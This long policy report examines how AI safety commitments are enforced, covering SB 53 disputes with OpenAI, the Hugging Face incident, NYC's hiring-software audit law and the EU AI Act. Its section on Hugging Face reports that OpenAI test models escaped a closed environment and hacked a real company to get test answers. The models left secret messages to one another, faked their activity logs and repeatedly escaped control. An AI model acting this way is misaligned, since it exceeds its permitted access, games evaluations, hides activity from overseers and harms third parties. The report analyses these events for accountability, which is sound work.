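Investors can sue over false safety claims in some cases where customers cannot. Under the main US anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misstated or left out something important, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The standard is lower for documents used to sell new shares, where buyers generally do not have to prove that the issuer knew a statement was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can also bring cases. In January 2025 it settled one, without imposing a fine, with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI ordering systems to restaurants, over misleading statements about its product.

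This route is becoming more relevant as AI developers sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports, and concedes that errors, misalignment or security exploits may have real-world consequences. Such warnings protect a company because investors cannot easily complain of a risk they were told about, but the protection is weaker if the company describes as a possibility something that has already happened.

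The accord could make such cases easier to bring. If an auditor tells a board committee that a control has failed, and the company keeps telling investors that its controls work, its directors would find it hard to claim they did not know. Investors might also obtain the auditor's report during a lawsuit. But company lawyers can foresee this, and may prefer an auditor who writes cautiously or reports through them so that the findings stay confidential. Share prices are also a crude measure of danger. If a skipped test never becomes public, or investors do not care about it, investors lose no money and have no claim.

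### Informal pressure, and whether it amounts to licensing

The White House can also pressure companies. The Biden administration said it would do so in 2023, when chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever" in the federal government to enforce the first commitments. Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact outline of how it would do this. The means of pressure became more visible in 2026.

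On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for cyber operations. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and says the government has no authority to approve or block a launch. The order expressly ruled out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the broad launch got what Axios described as a green light. In early August the administration reportedly finished the testing framework the June order had called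 for, but did not publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. It says the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without publishing a rule or issuing a decision that a company can easily challenge. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president with the same powers could hold back one company's model and allow a rival's for political reasons.

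The counterargument is that participation is voluntary. The June order gives officials no power to stop a release, OpenAI agreed to the government's request, and export controls are a separate legal power that predates the testing scheme. This is right about the legal text but less convincing about OpenAI's position in late June, because the company had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. Still, one withdrawal and one launch delayed by 12 days are weak evidence of a settled licensing system. A better test would be a developer that declined to take part and released its model anyway. If the government took no action against it, the scheme would be voluntary in practice.

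The pressure continued after the accord. When the State Department said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Yet at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering areas including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which labs would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways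 of getting round a model's safeguards).

Of the four routes, informal pressure has moved developers fastest because officials do not have to prove a breach or wait for a court. Without those checks, it is a poor way to enforce a promise. Officials can cut off a company's access to its market even if it has kept every commitment, and they may overlook several broken commitments if the company is on good terms with the White House. Because the August framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a delayed model failed a test, or which test.

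### Self-regulation with gaps, or too little regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful about the accord than most safety advocates. Its analyst Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions remain unanswered. Audits and board oversight are familiar management tools that firms can adopt without waiting for Congress. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, likewise told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is intended to balance room for innovation with regulation.

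Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks this cannot work without "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubts it is wise to put so much faith in self-policing when hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve. The accord's signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

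The two camps are closer on secrecy than on legislation. In August Londoño criticised the unpublished testing framework because outsiders would not know what the government was testing or what it found. He also asked, in a passage quoted in Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), whether a lab that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damages after getting the government's approval. His objection to secret tests applies equally to an audit that only the board will read. Publishing a summary of each audit, with security details removed, would address much of this objection without a new regulator. It would also make deception law easier to enforce, because if a company misdescribed its auditor's findings, a state attorney general could check that specific public claim against the full report.

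## Testing a law that holds companies to their own safety plans: California

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety plans. The state attorney general can sue a company for breaking its plan without having to show that it misled a customer or cost an investor money. The law therefore goes clearly further than the White House accord. In its first eleven months, a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of breaching it on two occasions, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The state sued over the break-in, but under older laws.

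### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required leading AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left those requirements out of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

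The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main duties, from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are these:

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline |
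|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Continuous, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their catastrophic-risk assessments in summary | Before or at release |
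| Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |

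Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

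The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it then does, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. SB 53 does not set the danger thresholds or the safeguards. For instance, a company must describe how it "approaches" the use of outside evaluators, so it could presumably answer that it rarely uses them.

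The law gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid them to tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a protected employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

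A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

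The law provides limited means of detecting violations. Developers and members of the public can file reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal described on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review what developers send, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or demand its records. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Attorney General Rob Bonta can issue subpoenas and planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for the new AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish, as the Midas Project did for both of its allegations against OpenAI.

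### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for rating dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

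The framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not show that ability, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

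The ambiguity gives OpenAI only a limited defense. A court would hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule, but OpenAI wrote this rule and could have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no matching excuse for failing to comply with a framework. An honest misreading might therefore lower the penalty but still count as a breach.

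The question of fact is harder for outsiders to settle. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That gives reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a model can do well on a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy the company had in mind. A regulator would need to see the substitute tests, their results and the pass mark, and to check that OpenAI chose the pass mark before seeing the results.

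OpenAI put its clarification in the safety report released with the model. SB 53's rule on changes to safety plans does little to discourage this kind of timing. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, drops a safeguard from its plan on Monday and releases a model on Tuesday. Read literally, the law gives it until the following month to publish the weaker plan. A court might hold Larkfield to the old text until then, but the statute doesn't settle this.

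The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, it had announced no finding or case over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so a ruling against the company would come too late to affect how it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. It committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning it a tier from one to three for each:

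- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each tier has its own safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards (OpenAI's safety reports) for the company's next three major releases contained no tiers. These were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

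OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. OpenAI said that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements.

That answer is reasonable for cyber risk, where the public got a rating under a different name. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI's models had also just illustrated the risk by breaking out of a test.

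OpenAI might also have assigned the tiers privately, since promising to assign a tier doesn't quite amount to promising to publish it. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish, by the time of release, summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its framework. If it did, it needs to explain why the results are missing from its system cards. The law lets a company withhold details for reasons such as security, but the company must normally describe what it withheld and why.

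The June preview is the weakest of the three examples because OpenAI gave it only to a small group of partners. SB 53 does not count a model as deployed if outsiders receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Whether that exception applies depends on what the partners were doing with the model.

On the public evidence, this allegation is stronger than the first, because checking whether a system card contains a tier for loss of control doesn't require interpreting a clause about autonomy or trusting a company's private tests. The possible fine is less clear, because SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. At $1 million per violation, the total would be $3 million if each of the three models counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counts separately for each model. The attorney general has announced no action on this allegation either.

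### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how they got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

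The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

Much of what the public knows comes from a review in late August by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them investigate when no law required it to. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But the review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the groups also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well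 it had responded, which are the questions an enforcer would start with.

### Why the incident fell below the reporting threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The likely reason is in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches:

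| What the law counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face facts |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without authority, and this causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
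| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The first three branches of the definition require that someone has already been harmed. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the definition in July and concluded that only the fourth branch could apply and that each of its elements was uncertain.

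Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception because, at the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The secret messages and faked logs have since made deception much easier to establish. The exception for tests probably doesn't protect OpenAI. Its test was designed to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, and they knew of no sign that its designers had planned for an attack on a real company.

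The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the main obstacle to requiring a report. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an attempt to steal test answers falls far short of that. Snow's view was defensible when he gave it and looked weaker after the August review, but a company that would rather not report can still make a reasonable argument from the law's wording.

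A company also needs to know a lot about an incident before it can tell whether the fourth branch applies. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce that information, not depend on it. Even a mandatory report would have contained little, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary announcement covered most of that.

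In reply, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That is a fair point, because an agency that receives too many trivial reports could miss a serious one. But OpenAI later told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 short reports from one of the world's largest developers would hardly overwhelm a state agency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a sensible compromise, with brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a few. They would also give officials the power to ask follow-up questions.

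SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. This is hard to verify because the bill never took effect, but its yearly audits would at least have given an outsider a reason to examine OpenAI's test environment before the hack.

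### The same facts in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena found that both laws define the term exactly as California does, so the same analysis applies. The first three parts of the definition are not met because there was no serious harm, and the fourth depends on whether the hack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Any difference in the states' deadlines or fines would matter only if an incident met the definition.

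The shared wording lets a company use one reporting procedure in all three states, but it also leaves the same gap in all three laws. If OpenAI's lawyers decided that the company owed California no report, they could use the same reasoning for the other two states. One state could still interpret the fourth branch more broadly, and a developer that reported there would find it awkward to tell the others that nothing reportable had happened.

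### The subpoena and the lawsuit

The reporting threshold did not bind California's attorney general. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to its notice *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

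On 16 November Bonta sued two OpenAI entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. That was four months to the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which is fast for a case of this complexity. The California Attorney General makes three main allegations:

1. OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and in the preceding weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.
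2. It misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions, when it was not following its own internal policies.
3. It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The complaint also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held health information and on OpenAI's own internal systems. No court has tested any of these allegations. The figure of more than 80 losses of control is better supported, because Bonta attributes it to an admission by OpenAI. However, the figure could count an agent that briefly reached a website it should not have the same as an agent that attacked a company.

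OpenAI denies that it hides its problems. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading labs have found in their own models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards, a new system for spotting agents that depart from instructions, and the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

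Pusateri is right that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. If rivals did the same thing and only OpenAI is sued, OpenAI can reasonably complain of unfair treatment, but that is a poor defence to the claim that its own assurances were false. The dispute over cooperation should be easier to resolve, because a judge can compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

Bonta repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News coverage up to early December reports no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI in court.

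### Why the state used older laws

The suit rests on two older bodies of law, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, public nuisance law, lets the state act against something that endangers or interferes with a whole community. The complaint's title page cites both laws but not SB 53.

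The most obvious explanation is that a claim against OpenAI for failing to report the hack would have been weak. A state official had told lawmakers three months earlier that the company did not have to report it, and OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted him.

A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework looks more promising but may still be hard to prove. SB 53 requires the framework to address the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. But he refers to "internal policies", which may not be the same as the published framework. To prove a breach of the framework, he would have to match a specific commitment to specific conduct, and he says OpenAI has withheld the records that would show what it did. The case about misleading assurances can instead start from OpenAI's public statements.

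The remedies probably mattered as much as the evidence. SB 53's only remedy when a company breaks its framework is a fine. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful, which he can request under the older laws. Those laws may also allow larger fines. The Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so 400 customers would be enough to reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

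The lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues had pointed out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 created no new liability for harm and that general rules such as the law on false advertising could still apply to a published framework. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, so Bonta gave up nothing by starting with the older ones.

For the same reason, his choice doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, or that his office examined the Midas Project's allegations and found them weak. Those allegations concern the release of particular models, while the suit concerns what happened during testing, and the office may still be investigating the allegations. The state could add an SB 53 claim later if OpenAI's records support one. It might not need a new legal ground, because the Unfair Competition Law lets prosecutors treat a breach of another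 statute as an unlawful business practice.

The choice is better evidence about how SB 53 is designed. When a frontier model attacked a real company, the law did not lead to a mandatory report and provided no way to make the developer test more safely. It may have done some less visible good by making companies write down commitments that a prosecutor can later quote. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

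The first official figures may not answer her question. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from protected employees. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether developers lost control of their models without hurting anyone. The employee reports could be more informative, because staff may report any breach of SB 53, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, even if no incident has met the threshold.

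## Measuring compliance with a disclosure law: New York City's rule on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, a light-touch rule on hiring software, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, two and a half years before California's SB 53 took effect. Researchers have since counted how many employers publish what the law requires, and state auditors have tested the agency that enforces it.

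### What employers owe

Local Law 144 applies to some software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

1. Have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity.
2. Post a summary of the latest audit "clearly and conspicuously" on its website.
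3. Tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses.

The law lets an employer keep using a tool even if the audit shows that it favours one group, although other discrimination laws still apply. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the rationale is that candidates who know about the bias can apply elsewhere, and that the risk of a federal discrimination case gives employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

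Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify what counts as one violation. If an employer uses an unaudited tool on 200 applicants in a day, the maximum penalty could be $1,500 or $300,000, depending on whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. Job seekers cannot sue under the law, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it mainly by responding to complaints.

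### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women and selects 200 of the men and 108 of the women for an interview. The selection rates are 50% for men and 36% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Such a ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, but it makes scrutiny more likely. In this example, 12 more women would have needed interviews for the ratio to reach 0.8.

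Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 212 of the 400 men and 138 of the 300 women score above it. The rates are 53% and 46%, for a ratio of 0.87. But if the employer interviews only the 308 highest scorers, they could be the same 200 men and 108 women as before, and the ratio would be 0.72. An audit based on the median can therefore miss a bias that appears only near the top of the ranking.

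Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

### Why employers can decide that the law doesn't apply

The city's rules limit the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets this test only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

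Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If one gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, it needs an audit. If the other gives the score and an interview 40% each, it apparently doesn't, because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. Candidates cannot see these weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view of whether it is covered.

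### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues checked compliance in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They saved anything that might be relevant, and the researchers removed the false positives. The researchers also found two more audits by contacting the employers.

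| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and several of them are lawful:

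| Why the students might have found nothing | Would this be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its use of the tool |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes |
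| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may be right, but the researchers had no power to check.

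Even the 18 audits are an imperfect count of covered employers that complied, because one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law. The sample also leans towards firms that hire graduates for professional jobs, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, which seems suspiciously few. In a companion study, people in the audit industry estimated that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also described clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but their account is consistent with the published ratios. An employer with a bad result may decide that a city fine is a smaller risk than publishing evidence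 for a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective".

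The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received very few complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department testified in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number, and described its approach as "education-first".

Some complaints probably never reached the department. 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's hotline for information and complaints, failed to get through to it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of the breach. Most of the test calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools.

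If real callers fared as badly, the department heard from only about one in four of them. Even four times as many complaints would be a small number, so lost calls cannot be the main reason it received so few. A rejected applicant usually does not know that software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Privacy regulators also rely on complaints, but people tend to know which companies they have given their data to.

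The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 were actual violations and included the one the department had found, the department missed 16 of them. Its reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

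A handful of employers could account for most of the 17 potential violations. A bigger limitation is that all 32 companies in the sample had already published an audit, so they were among the employers most likely to be trying to comply. Checking them cannot show how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement, but that the department rarely used it. The review of the 32 companies partly supports the Comptroller's conclusion, because it shows that the department could at least examine public documents on its own initiative.

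### The city's reply and its new resources

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations more often.

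But Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified. Its claim about widespread non-compliance is hard to credit because it had examined companies that published audits, missed most of the apparent problems there, and then declined work that could have shown how common breaches were elsewhere.

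The argument about resources has weakened in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner early in the year. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and other systems. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out a strategy emphasising enforcement of existing laws in a speech shortly before an October City Council hearing on AI. The council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

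This gives the department more capacity, but little yet indicates how much of it will go to Local Law 144. WilmerHale lists pricing and subscription cancellation as other early priorities. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation was still writing about what would happen "if" the department implemented the audit's recommendations.

### Separating low compliance, narrow coverage and weak detection

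The students' result for employers with openings in New York, 14 audits from 267 employers, fits very different situations. These three are invented, but each would produce the same count:

| Explanation | Employers the law covers | Covered employers that publish an audit | Audits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Low compliance | 140 | 14 | 14 |
| Weak detection | 28 | 28 | 14 |

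Compliance is 100% in the first and third cases and 10% in the second, so stronger penalties would help only in the second. Under narrow coverage, the city would have to change the definition to reach more employers. Under weak detection, it would need a better way to find the documents, and the obvious one would be a central register of audits, which the city doesn't have.

To measure coverage, the department would need to know how many employers use software that scores candidates and how much weight they give the scores. It could survey a random sample of employers, who would be legally required to answer. Another option is to require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such software and, if it considers itself exempt, why. Employers that now say nothing would have to make a statement an inspector could check.

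Wright and colleagues would go further and cover any system that scores or ranks candidates, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Connecticut's SB 5 partly does this. From October 2027, it will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors count for more. It requires notices but not bias audits, so outsiders will have less to examine.

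Measuring compliance requires a random sample of covered employers, including those that have published nothing. Inspectors would also have to see how each employer uses its software, because a website cannot show whether the software's score outweighed an interview.

Testers can check detection using cases where they already know the right answer. The Comptroller did this with the test calls, and comparing two reviews of the same 32 companies served a similar purpose. Researchers could give students some employers known to have posted an audit and record how many the students find. Two audits turned up only after the researchers contacted employers, which suggests that the search missed at least 11% of the 18 audits.

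The department could start with two of the 13 employers that the student survey found had published a notice. Those two had no published audit that anyone could find, and because they had told applicants that they used a covered tool, they would have trouble arguing that the law didn't apply. The department could also ask audit firms which New York employers they have worked for and compare the answers with what those employers have posted, which would help it find employers that paid for an audit and then kept it private.

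## Judging a strict law by its staff, powers and first steps: the EU AI Act

State auditors had two years of enforcement to examine when they reviewed New York City's hiring law. The EU AI Act has a much shorter enforcement record, though it gives regulators much larger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, have them taken off the European market and fine their developers. By early December it had publicly used only its mildest power, asking questions. For now, the best evidence about enforcement is the Commission's powers, staffing and first steps.

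### What providers owe

The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must do:

- document certain information about the model and give it to the authorities or to businesses that build on the model
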